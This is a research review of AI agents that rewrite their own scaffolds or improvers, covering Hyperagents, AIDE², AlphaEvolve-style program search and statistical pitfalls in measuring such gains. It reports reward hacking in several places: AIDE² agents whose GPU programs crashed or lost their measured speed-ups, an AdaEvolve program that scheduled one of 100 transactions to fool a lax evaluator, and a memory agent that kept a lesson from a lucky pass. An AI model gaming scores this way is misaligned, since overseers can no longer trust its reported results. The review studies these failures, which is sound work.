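A coding agent that has rewritten its scaffold may repair more software without getting better at improving the scaffold further. Researchers have begun to measure skill at improving agents separately from skill at tasks. In one experiment, skill at improving agents grew and carried over to a new field. No experiment has yet shown gains that compound, with each improvement making the next one larger or easier to find.

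### Why the improver matters

The improver is the part of a system that proposes changes to an agent. If the improver stays the same, the agent can keep getting better, but each round tends to add less as the easy changes run out. For example, if the first round adds 4 points and each later round adds 20% less than the one before, the total gain approaches 4 / (1 − 0.8) = 20 points.

Now suppose each round also makes the improver 10% more effective. Each round then adds 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 times as much as the last, and the total approaches 33 points. The gains stop shrinking if the improver becomes 25% more effective each round, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and they compound only if it improves faster than that.

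The Darwin Gödel Machine did worse when its original agent wrote every modification than when later agents wrote them. Both its tasks and its self-modifications involve programming, so getting better at one can help with the other. An agent that learns to write better poetry doesn't have this advantage when it edits its own code.

### Hyperagents: an improver that can edit itself

The Darwin system used a procedure written for coding to turn a failed task into an instruction for the next modification, and it could not change that procedure. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removed this restriction. A hyperagent is a single program containing both a task agent and an improver. The improver receives the code, earlier test results and the number of rounds left, and it may change any part of the program, including itself. In the main experiments, it could not change how the system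 scored agents or chose which ones to modify.

The editable improver made no clear difference in programming. Over five runs, the median score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose from 8.4% to 26.7%, a gain similar to the Darwin system's. The editable improver did help with predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and with writing reward functions for training a simulated robot.

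| System | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents with a fixed improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Darwin system, written for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin system, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents with an editable improver | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The editable improver did significantly better than the fixed one in both fields. Its lead over the hand-adapted Darwin system was not statistically significant, so it roughly replaced the work of adapting the system by hand.

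To test whether the improver had learned something general, the researchers moved it to a third field, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the improver and measured

imp@50 = test score of the best new agent after 50 rounds − test score of the starting agent.

Freezing the improver means that the score depends on what it had already learned. They also moved the task agent and the improver separately.

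| What came from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

This is good evidence that the improver itself had become more useful. It had built a tool for tracking scores across rounds and a memory for storing its conclusions, both useful in any field. In one memory entry, it wrote that the 55th version of the paper reviewer was the most accurate but too harsh, that the 64th was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them.

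The size of the gain, however, is misleading. The starting agent scored zero at mathematics grading because its answers were in the wrong format, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in paper review. An improver that fixes the format can gain dozens of points before it makes the grader any better at judging the work. A more realistic test started from ProofAutoGrader, a human-designed grader that already worked. After 200 rounds with a transferred improver, its accuracy on the full grading benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%.

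To test whether the advantage would keep growing, the researchers also ran the full system for 200 rounds, letting the improver edit itself again. Runs that began with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.640 and runs that began from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that could easily be chance. Compounding should have widened the gap, but the runs from scratch nearly caught up. A ceiling on scores may have hidden some of the advantage, since ProofAutoGrader scored only 0.670 on the same test. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

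### Harness²: a memory for the improver

*Harness²* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolated the improver's experience differently. Its system revises an agent's scaffold separately for each task, then restores the original scaffold before the next task. Only the improver carries anything forward, in a library of past scaffolds and notes on which changes worked. Claude Opus 4.8 writes the revisions, and the weaker Gemini 3.5 Flash carries out the tasks.

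| Version | WorkBuddy-Bench (office, web and coding work) | JobBench (professional tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original scaffold | 72.4 | 31.5 |
| Revised scaffold, no library | 74.4 | 34.2 |
| Revised scaffold, with library | 77.5 | 36.0 |

The library contributed 3.1 of the 5.1 points gained on WorkBuddy-Bench and 1.8 of the 4.5 on JobBench. Neither contribution is certain, because standard deviations across three runs exceeded two points. A library built on JobBench also raised scores on the three parts of WorkBuddy-Bench by 0.5 to 2.9 points. These results suggest that improvers can learn from experience, though the benefit is modest and the instructions that guide each revision never change.

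### AIDE²: rewriting a research agent

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², the closest test so far of an agent improving AI research. All five authors work for Weco AI, which makes the agent, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives some code and a measure of its quality, such as a model's accuracy. It edits and tests the code until it has spent a fixed number of dollars, which must cover both its own model calls and the cost of running its solutions. It then submits one solution, which the system scores on hidden data. An agent's grade is its average hidden score over T tasks:

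g(agent) = (hidden score on task 1 + … + hidden score on task T) / T.

In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier versions and their grades, then rewrites the code of the best one. The system accepts the new version only if its grade is higher. The fixed budget prevents a version from winning by spending more, and the hidden data makes it harder to win by exploiting the visible score. About a quarter of the rejected versions that received a grade had beaten the current best on the visible score.

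The tasks involve training machine-learning models, solving combinatorial puzzles and improving other agents' scaffolds. The inner agent runs on Gemini 3 Flash and began as a stripped-down version of an older Weco product. The outer agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.7, was Weco's current production agent, which human engineers had developed over two years.

In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the system accepted seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the production agent's 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites. The accepted agent no longer put the full history of its work into every prompt, which left more of the budget for new attempts. It also switched between five broad strategies when progress stalled. Another rewrite repaired a scoring script that had failed a whole task whenever a single test case crashed, so part of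 the higher grade may come from better scoring.

Srikanth and colleagues then tested the agents on four benchmarks that the search had not used. Higher scores are better, and the table includes standard errors.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Production agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1536 ± 33 | 1713 ± 26 | 1790 ± 9 | 1511 ± 35 |
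| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.708 ± 0.007 |
| FML-Bench (machine-learning research) | 15.0% ± 0.9 | 19.7% ± 1.2 | 19.9% ± 1.1 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 0.404 ± 0.193 |

The final agent clearly improved on its starting point, but its advantage over the production agent is less consistent. The two tied on FML-Bench, and the final agent led by about one standard error on MLE-Bench. Its lead on ALE-Bench is large, but the production agent was a weak baseline there, doing no better than the stripped-down starting agent. The weather result comes from three runs of a single task. Both evolved agents found nearly the same solution in every run, while the production agent found it at most once.

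Most of the progress on these benchmarks came by step 47. The two later rewrites added 77 points on ALE-Bench and almost nothing elsewhere.

The agents also became less prone to reward hacking, which means raising a measured score without achieving the intended result. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents speed up small programs for graphics processors, measured each program in isolation, and then put it into a real training run. They counted a case as reward hacking if the program crashed in the training run or lost more than half of its measured speed-up. The rate fell from 55% (21 of 38 cases) to 32% (12 cases). The production agent's rate was 39%, only three cases more than the final agent's. One rewrite had added a standing reminder that hidden data would decide the score, which may have helped, but the researchers could not tell which changes were responsible.

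### Putting the new agent in the improver's role

The production agent wrote every proposal in the eight-day run, so the seven accepted rewrites show that the inner agent got better at research tasks, but not that it got better at improving agents. To test that separately, Srikanth and colleagues gave the outer role to the agent from step 47 and compared it with the production agent in the same role, using three runs of 50 steps each. Both improvers started from the same inner agent.

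The average final grade was 0.780 with the evolved agent as improver and 0.782 with the production agent. The evolved agent's average levelled off after about 20 steps and the production agent's after about 40, which could mean that the evolved agent finds improvements faster. Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive because each agent had three runs and the results varied widely between them.

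The evolved agent had matched or beaten the production agent on all four held-out benchmarks, yet it showed no measurable advantage as an improver. This may be because the grade has a ceiling, since the original run also ended close to 0.78. The comparison also leaves out the original stripped-down agent, so the evolved agent may be a much better improver than the agent it started from, even if it is no better than a product that people spent two years developing.

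In both Hyperagents and AIDE², people set the tests used to measure improvement. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call improvement against a fixed outside standard "bounded self-refinement". Nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed describe this kind of improvement.

### How strong the feedback would have to be

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI progress would speed up without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Their basic condition is

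e₁ + e₂ × e₃ > 1.

Each term measures the percentage effect of a 1% increase. e₁ is the effect of better algorithms on the pace of further algorithmic progress, leaving aside help from AI, and it is below 1 when ideas get harder to find. e₂ is the effect of more capable AI on that pace, and e₃ is the effect of better algorithms on AI capability. If e₁ = 0.4, e₂ = 0.5 and e₃ = 0.8, the total, e₁ + e₂e₃, is 0.8 and progress slows down. Raising e₂ to 0.8 brings the total to 1.04, and progress accelerates.

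Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would require each one-unit rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general scale of model capability, to raise AI research productivity by at least 15%. They put the actual figure since the launch of coding agents at about 9%, based on speed-ups reported by engineers, and see signs that it is rising. In a 2026 note published by METR, which evaluates AI systems, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

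This estimate covers all of AI development, including training new models. AIDE² could change only a scaffold, so it tests a small part of that loop. It does illustrate one bottleneck in the economic model, the computing power needed for experiments. Testing a candidate agent cost much more than proposing one, so a better improver would save money mainly by needing fewer candidates.

A run of successful rewrites is also weak evidence of compounding, as Burtsev (2026) argues in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*. His model compares the strength of feedback with the growing difficulty of research:

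R = χ × a / σ.

Here a is how much a gain in capability could raise later research productivity, χ is the share of that benefit that remains after testing and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. Gains compound only if R is above 1. In the simplest version of the model, more money or more researchers speed up progress without changing R, so heavy spending alone can produce a steep progress curve. Measuring R requires estimates of feedback and difficulty over several generations of improvers, but the AIDE² experiment replaced the improver only once.

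## How much does an evolving database of programs add to a frozen model?

While AIDE² searches for a better agent, which can then take on other tasks, FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and similar systems search for a better program for one problem, such as fitting circles into a square. They keep candidate programs in a database and show some of them to a frozen model as material for its next attempt. Such searches have broken mathematical records and sped up code that Google runs every day. But when researchers gave much simpler searches the same budget, the results were often as good.

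### How FunSearch builds on earlier programs

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, introduced FunSearch for problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to score. One such problem is finding the largest cap set in n dimensions. A cap set is a set of points, with every coordinate 0, 1 or 2, in which no three points add up to a multiple of 3 in every coordinate. In eight dimensions there are 6,561 points to choose from, far too many to try every selection.

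People write most of the program, which starts with an empty set and keeps adding the highest-priority point that doesn't break the rule. The model writes only the short function that assigns priorities, and the first version of this function gives every point the same priority.

In each round, the scaffold puts two earlier functions from the database in a prompt, with the lower-scoring one first. It ends the prompt with the heading of a third function, and the model writes the body. An evaluator runs the completed program and counts the points in the resulting set. If the program finishes in time and the set is valid, the scaffold stores the new function with its score in the database, where it can be selected for later prompts.

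If the model saw only the best functions, the candidates could soon become too alike. FunSearch therefore divides the database into separate populations called islands. Every four hours it empties the worse half of them and restarts each with the best function from a surviving island. Within an island, it groups functions that have the same scores on every test input and picks group i with probability

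P(i) = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σ e^(sⱼ/T), summed over all groups j.

Here s is a group's score, and T is a setting that falls as the island fills up and then returns to its starting value. If two groups score 10 and 9, the scaffold picks the better one 73% of the time when T is 1 and 98% when T is 0.25.

### Cap sets and bin packing

FunSearch ran on Codey, a fast coding model, and needed about a million samples for its results. It found a 512-point cap set in eight dimensions, larger than any known before. Only 4 of 140 runs (about 3%) found it. At that rate, a researcher would need about 24 runs for an even chance of success and about 80 for a 90% chance.

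A related search for admissible sets, which describe how to combine small cap sets into large ones, was more reliable, finding a full-size set in 60% of its runs. This raised the lower bound on the growth rate of cap sets from 2.2180 to 2.2184. The researchers then read the winning program and saw that it treated certain groups of coordinates symmetrically. They restricted the next search to symmetric sets, which raised the bound to 2.2202. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came after people had interpreted the first result and narrowed the search.

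Romera-Paredes and colleagues also applied FunSearch to bin packing, where items of different sizes arrive one at a time and must go into as few bins as possible. A common rule, "best fit", puts each item in the fullest bin that still has room for it, while "first fit" uses the first bin with room. FunSearch started from best fit and evolved the function that ranks the bins. The table shows how many more bins each rule used than a theoretical minimum.

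| Rule | OR1 (smallest benchmark set) | OR4 (largest benchmark set) | Simulated, 5,000 items | Simulated, 100,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fit | 6.42% | 5.23% | 4.23% | 4.00% |
| Best fit | 5.81% | 4.94% | 3.98% | 3.79% |
| FunSearch | 5.30% | 2.47% | 0.68% | 0.03% |

Every run beat the older rules. For the benchmark sets, the search used only generated examples of the smallest size, so the result on OR4 is a gain on larger problems that the search had not seen. The evolved rules typically put an item in a nearly full bin only when the fit is very tight, which avoids leaving small gaps that no later item can fill.

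### What AlphaEvolve adds

Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, extended the method to larger programs and stronger models.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test a program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many accelerators at once |
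| What the prompt contains | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, test results, instructions, relevant literature |
| Effect of a stronger model | No benefit | Better results |

AlphaEvolve used Gemini 2.0 Flash to produce many proposals quickly and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional stronger ones. For many mathematical problems, the evolved program was a search procedure. It received the best construction found so far and a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve it. Part of the progress on these problems therefore came from ordinary numerical computation, with no further calls to the model.

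Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% of them and improved on it in about 20%. Many of the matched results may already be the best possible. Some improvements were tiny. For example, the upper bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. In the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one, the record in 11 dimensions rose from 592 to 593.

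AlphaEvolve also improved the best known methods for multiplying matrices of 14 sizes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the method derived from Volker Strassen's 1969 work. AlphaEvolve produced the program that found these methods by making 15 successive changes to a standard optimisation program. A search without a database would have had to make all 15 changes in a single proposal.

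### AlphaEvolve's engineering results at Google

When Google's scheduler assigns jobs to machines, a machine can run out of memory while its processors sit idle. AlphaEvolve started from the rule in use and evolved a replacement that scores each available machine:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m).

Here c is the job's share of the machine's free processing power, and m is its share of the free memory. A job that needs half of each scores −3. A job that needs 80% of the processing power and 20% of the memory scores −5.25, so the scheduler prefers machines where the job uses both resources evenly. The new rule beat the old one on recent workloads that the search had not used. Google then deployed it throughout its data centres, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

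AlphaEvolve also found a better way to divide the work in matrix code used to train Gemini. The code ran 23% faster on average, which cut total training time by 1%. On graphics processors, AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a core routine in language models, by 32%. Its simplification of a circuit for one of Google's chips added less, because later design tools independently found the same change.

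These gains are in one respect more convincing than the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point gain, because AlphaEvolve started from code that Google's engineers had already optimised. But the comparison with existing code doesn't show how much the database contributed, since the model might have found the same improvements with a simpler method.

### AlphaEvolve without its main parts

Novikov and colleagues compared their full system with reduced versions on matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem. One version removed evolution by giving the model the same starting program every time, so later proposals could not build on earlier ones. Another left out the background information about the problem. Both did worse than the full system on both problems at the same computing budget. On matrix multiplication, results also got worse when the system used only a small model or evolved a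 single function instead of the whole file. The results for each version are averaged over three runs.

The experiment supports keeping earlier programs, but its baseline may be weak. Repeatedly editing one poor program can confine the model to that program's approach, while a model asked for a complete new program each time is free to try another.

### ShinkaEvolve and the number of samples

AlphaEvolve is a closed system, and its searches can require thousands of samples. *ShinkaEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source alternative designed to need fewer. The system changes how the search balances strong parent programs against unexplored ones, rejects proposals that are too similar to existing programs, and learns during the run which of several language models to call.

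ShinkaEvolve's best-known result is for packing 26 circles into a unit square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It reached 2.63598 in a run of 150 rounds that cost about $12, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.63586. The improvement is less than 0.005%, so the low cost is more notable.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) found in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* that some of this efficiency came from the prompt. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt states the best known score, suggests placing larger circles near the centre and names suitable optimisation tools. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in one of three with a prompt that only described the task. Six runs are too few for a precise estimate, but they show that a sample count means little unless the competing systems received the same hints.

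### The same budget spent on simpler searches

Gideoni and colleagues then compared ShinkaEvolve with two simple methods on nine of the AlphaEvolve problems. Fresh sampling generates complete programs independently and keeps the best. Sequential sampling generates a batch of 20 programs, then picks three at random from those that ran successfully, regardless of score, and includes them in the prompt for the next batch. After ten batches it starts from scratch.

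All three methods used Gemini 2.5 models, the same minimal prompts and a budget of $20 per problem. Robert Lange, one of ShinkaEvolve's creators, helped with its runs, and the researchers adjusted its settings because its default settings did worse. AlphaEvolve's published results are included for reference, but its budget is unknown and probably much larger. Higher scores are better on all five problems.

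| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Fresh sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle packing | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Heilbronn problem (spreading out 11 points in a triangle) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Sums and differences of sets | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
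| Kissing number in 11 dimensions | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

Of the nine problems, sequential sampling did better than ShinkaEvolve on four, tied on two and did worse on three. Fresh sampling did better than ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and did worse on five. ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem, so a different run might have changed some of these results.

Sequential sampling beat fresh sampling on four problems and lost on two, which suggests that showing the model earlier programs helps modestly. ShinkaEvolve's rules for choosing which programs to reuse produced no clear further benefit.

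The result does not hold against AlphaEvolve on every problem. None of the three $20 searches came near AlphaEvolve's kissing number, and all three fell well short on sums and differences of sets. A larger budget, better background information or AlphaEvolve itself could explain the gap. Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold at larger budgets. They cite a 2026 study in which Tsoukalas and colleagues spent hundreds of dollars per experiment and found a very simple search competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems.

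Results were similar in other fields. Each simple method beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest tasks from ALE-Bench, with 50 programs per problem. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, an agent built for machine-learning contests, on six of ten such contests with a 24-hour limit. Gideoni and colleagues also used search to design scaffolds for competition mathematics questions. The scaffolds selected by ShinkaEvolve and by fresh sampling performed about equally well, and a majority vote over repeated answers beat both.

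### Rankings that change with the budget

*CodeEvolve* (2025), another open-source system, beat OpenEvolve (an open reimplementation of AlphaEvolve) and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems at matched budgets. A ranking at one budget may not hold at another, however. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three search systems 40 times each on five tasks, with 200 proposals per run. They then used the records to calculate

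B(k, t) = the expected best score from k runs of t proposals each,

at a total cost of k × t proposals. On a task that plans data transfers between cloud servers, a system called EvoX came last of the three with one run but first with 40. The best way to divide a budget also varied. With about 800 proposals for a task in scheduling language-model requests, EvoX did best with 4 long runs and OpenEvolve with 36 short ones.

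More runs also give the search more chances to exploit a faulty evaluator. In another task, programs had to schedule 100 database transactions as efficiently as possible. The evaluator checked that a schedule was valid but not that it was complete. In 2 of 40 runs, a system called AdaEvolve found programs that scheduled one transaction and skipped the other 99. The higher of their two scores was over four times any previous result.

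The winning program usually descends from few of the programs that came before it. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of 100 rounds each. The chain of parents from the final best program back to the start had a median length of six on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests. About 30% of the lines the searches added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edits tuned numerical settings, but changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score.

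Some of these improvements did not carry over when Pelleriti and colleagues rescored the contest programs on the private tests, which the search had not used. On one problem, OpenEvolve's changes raised its rating by 1,606 points, while ShinkaEvolve's lowered its rating by 1,610, even though its public score had risen.

### What people contribute

Before a search can start, someone has to decide what a program may change and how to score it. Gideoni and colleagues measured how much these choices matter on a problem in Fourier analysis where the aim is to lower a bound. AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods matched that. The researchers then rewrote the problem to avoid numerical errors and allow a wider class of functions. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482. The new formulation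 lowered the bound about twenty times as much as searching within the old one had.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a 2026 study of people working with AlphaEvolve, followed subject experts who spent many months formulating their problems, looking for the constraints and scoring rules that led to valid solutions.

*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) explains that many details of an experiment become clear only once the first results arrive. Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, two mathematicians outside Google, suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made its discoveries and advised on how to formulate them. Gideoni and colleagues report that *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a later study of 67 problems, also found that a good formulation or a hint about a relevant theorem could determine whether AlphaEvolve improved a bound or got stuck.

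### A better program or a better agent?

An evolved program remains useful after the search ends. Google's scheduling rule continues to recover computing resources, and the bin-packing rule works on larger problems than those used in the search. But the model that wrote these programs is no better at the next problem. For each new problem, people supply another starting program and evaluator, and the search builds a new database.

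As Ren and colleagues use the term, self-improvement therefore includes evolving an agent's code but not evolving a bin-packing rule, which leaves the agent unchanged. AlphaEvolve's faster training code is an indirect case, because it speeds up the training of future Gemini models but doesn't change the current one.

Researchers could test whether a database makes an agent better at new problems by running the search on a second problem twice with the same budget, once with the first problem's database and once with an empty one. The difference in score would be a gain in the same sense as for memories and skills. The record scores of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve instead measure how far a frozen model can get on one problem with many attempts and a reliable evaluator.

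An assessor who ran FunSearch once on the eight-dimensional cap set problem would have had a 97% chance of missing the 512-point set, although the model and scaffold could produce it. A score from one attempt, or even one search, can therefore greatly understate what a user with a larger budget could achieve. Assessors can show this difference by reporting the best score at several budgets, next to the score from the same number of fresh samples. They also need to state which hints, starting program and evaluator people supplied, since a user with a better formulation may get better results with the same budget.

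The higher figure applies only to problems with a suitable evaluator. Romera-Paredes and colleagues found that FunSearch works best when testing is quick and the score reflects small improvements. In 2023 they excluded theorem proving because they saw no way to score partial progress, but by 2026 Tsoukalas and colleagues were using automated search to prove open theorems. This kind of search can therefore become usable on more problems after an assessment, even if the model stays the same.

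## How much of the gain is learning, and how much is compute, retries, leaks or chance?

Simple searches often matched evolving databases when given the same budget. Gains from memories, skills and rewritten scaffolds need similar scrutiny, because an agent can score higher without learning anything useful. It may have been lucky, had more attempts, received the tasks in a helpful order, or been given information about the test. Experiments that control for these explanations have erased some reported gains and reduced others, but a few large gains remain.

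### Noise between identical runs

*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) tested IBM's memory system on AppWorld. About 32 of the 168 tasks changed outcome between identical runs of DeepSeek-V3.2, even with a fixed random seed and the model's randomness setting at zero. The total score barely moved. The researchers now treat differences of fewer than about five tasks, or three percentage points, as noise.

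Memory adds another source of chance, because what an agent writes down depends on how its earlier tasks happened to go. Ye and colleagues at Salesforce re-tested Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank on three web benchmarks, running each method three times. They compared each method with an agent without memory on 12 groups of tasks, and scores varied more between runs with memory in 17 of the 24 comparisons. On WebArena's code-hosting tasks, for example, the best and worst runs were 4.4 points apart without memory and 7.8 points apart with ReasoningBank.

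An early lucky success can affect later tasks through an agent's memory, as happened in WebArena's map tasks. When the map site failed to load, the agent estimated driving times from straight-line distances. One question asked whether a university was within an hour's drive of the airport, and the grader only checked that the answer contained "yes". The agent's answer passed, so it saved the method as a lesson. The agent reused this kind of lesson more often when it had entered the memory earlier.

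When the number of runs rose from three to six, ReasoningBank's average gain on WebArena went from 1.5 points to 1.4 and p fell from 0.23 to 0.07, so a small real benefit is plausible but unproven. The evidence that memory increases variation is also weaker for other models. ReasoningBank increased variation in 7 of 12 comparisons with GPT-OSS-120B and 5 of 12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *The Resolution Hypothesis*, measured noise across 1,030 independent runs of seven methods that improve an agent's prompts, skills, memory or scaffold. Let σ be the standard deviation between repeated tests of the same finished product, such as a skill or memory. Let τ be the standard deviation in true quality between the products of separate runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of Δ points between two methods, at the usual 5% significance level, each method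 needs

N ≥ 2 × (2.8 / Δ)² × (τ² + σ²)

independent runs. In nine papers that Zeng and colleagues surveyed, the new method led its strongest rival by a median of 3.4 points. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, the combined standard deviation is typically about 4.1 points. Detecting a 3.4-point lead there takes 2 × (2.8 / 3.4)² × 4.1², or about 23 runs per method. Even the least noisy of their four benchmarks requires about five. Only 6 of the 171 results in the survey averaged over more than one run.

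Scores vary from run to run for agents that don't improve themselves, too. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) estimates that detecting a two-point improvement takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

Large gains are easier to confirm than small ones. Xue and colleagues ran one of their personal assistants three times. Memory raised its score for recalling facts by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard deviation of 0.04. The gain on technical procedures was 0.05, with the same standard deviation, which is too small to distinguish clearly from zero with only three runs.

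### Task order and unequal baselines

WebArena's default order happens to start with easy tasks. Without memory, the agent passed about 75% of the first tasks but under 40% of those after the 150th, so an agent with memory draws many of its first lessons from successes. Users may not start with their easiest requests, so Ye and colleagues also tested two random orders. The order doesn't affect the score of the agent without memory, because it treats each task separately.

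| Benchmark and order | No memory | Agent Workflow Memory | ReasoningBank |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, default | 54.8% | 54.1% | 56.3% |
| WebArena, two random orders | 54.8% | 49.1%, 49.8% | 49.8%, 50.7% |
| VisualWebArena (tasks with images), default | 54.9% | 54.5% | 55.6% |
| VisualWebArena, two random orders | 54.9% | 52.4%, 52.9% | 56.0%, 56.4% |
| SCUBA (customer-management software), default | 29.7% | 28.0% | 31.1% |

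Shuffling WebArena's tasks turned ReasoningBank's gain of 1.5 points into an average loss of 4.5. In one random order, ReasoningBank lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score by 3.6 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 1.0. On VisualWebArena, however, it did slightly better when the tasks were shuffled.

Ye and colleagues suspected that the model was writing poor lessons because it didn't know what the tasks and the environment allowed. They gave it the grading criteria and the browser's error messages, and told it not to recommend actions the browser couldn't perform. This raised ReasoningBank's scores in the two random orders by 2.9 and 1.1 points, but the agent still did better without memory. They report that the change recovered 31% of the loss, which is roughly correct if the loss is measured from ReasoningBank's score in the default order. If it is measured from the score of the agent without memory,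 the published scores imply about 44%.

Unequal starting points can also make one memory method look better than another. Jayaram and colleagues' system reached 89.3% on AppWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2, while ACE, which maintains a playbook of lessons, reached 80.4%. Most of that lead came from the agents' different prompts, since without memory they already scored 79.8% and 72.0%. Memory added 9.5 points to the first and 8.4 to the second, a difference of about two tasks.

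### Picking the luckiest candidate

A search that tests many candidates and keeps the highest-scoring one tends to pick one that was lucky. Suppose a system produces 80 agents that all have a true success rate of 20%, and tests each on 60 tasks. The standard error of each score is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 60) = 0.052, or 5.2 points. On average, the highest of 80 such scores is about 2.4 standard errors above the true rate, so the highest-scoring agent will score about 32%, a gain of 12 points due entirely to chance.

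Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a more general formula:

expected overstatement = (1 − h) × s × κ.

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, and h is the share of their variance that comes from real differences. κ is the average number of standard deviations by which the best score exceeds the mean, and it grows with the number of candidates. In the example above, h is 0 and κ is 2.4. If real differences accounted for half of the variance, s would be 7.3 points and the winner's score would still be about 9 points too high.

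Luck of this size can't explain the Darwin Gödel Machine's 30-point rise on SWE-bench Verified. It may explain part of the Polyglot result, where the gain was 24.0 points on the 50 tasks that guided the search but 16.5 on the full benchmark. The agent may also have adapted to those 50 tasks in ways that helped less on the others.

Hu and Tang measured the overstatement in small Qwen models that rewrote their own instructions for sorting questions and bank customers' messages and for solving school mathematics problems. Each system kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small selection set, and Hu and Tang checked the results on 600 separate items. The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items in the selection set, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped, but only 4% to 39% of later rewrites improved on the version they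 were meant to replace.

Zeng and colleagues found a similar pattern on Terminal-Bench with GEPA, which rewrites prompts, and SkillOpt-Lite, which writes skills. During the search, scores appeared to rise by 6.9 to 9.0 points. When they retested the same versions on the same tasks, with eight attempts per task instead of one, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. The apparent gains came from lucky attempts. Overfitting to the tasks can't explain the drop, because the retest used the same ones.

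The researchers also built a pool of 100 skills to test whether a search could find the good ones. After one attempt with each skill, the higher-scoring of two skills was the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. They argue that models do write good skills, but searches fail because they can't identify them.

Luck could explain some of Zeng and colleagues' evidence that models do write good skills. In another pool of 100 skills, the best succeeded in 57.5% of attempts, compared with an average of 49.2%. But each skill had only 160 attempts, so the best of 100 identical skills could have that large a lead by chance. In a separate analysis, they chose the best skill for each task and compared the result with simulated skills of equal quality. The real skills did about 3 points better, which is a more credible estimate of the improvement available.

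This seems to conflict with GRASP, where testing each edit before keeping it added 25 to 33 points. The results probably differ because the effects differ in size. GRASP's medical agent had recurring faults, so one good edit could fix several practice tasks at once. GRASP's test can detect an improvement that large, but one noisy attempt at a varied set of tasks can't detect a small one.

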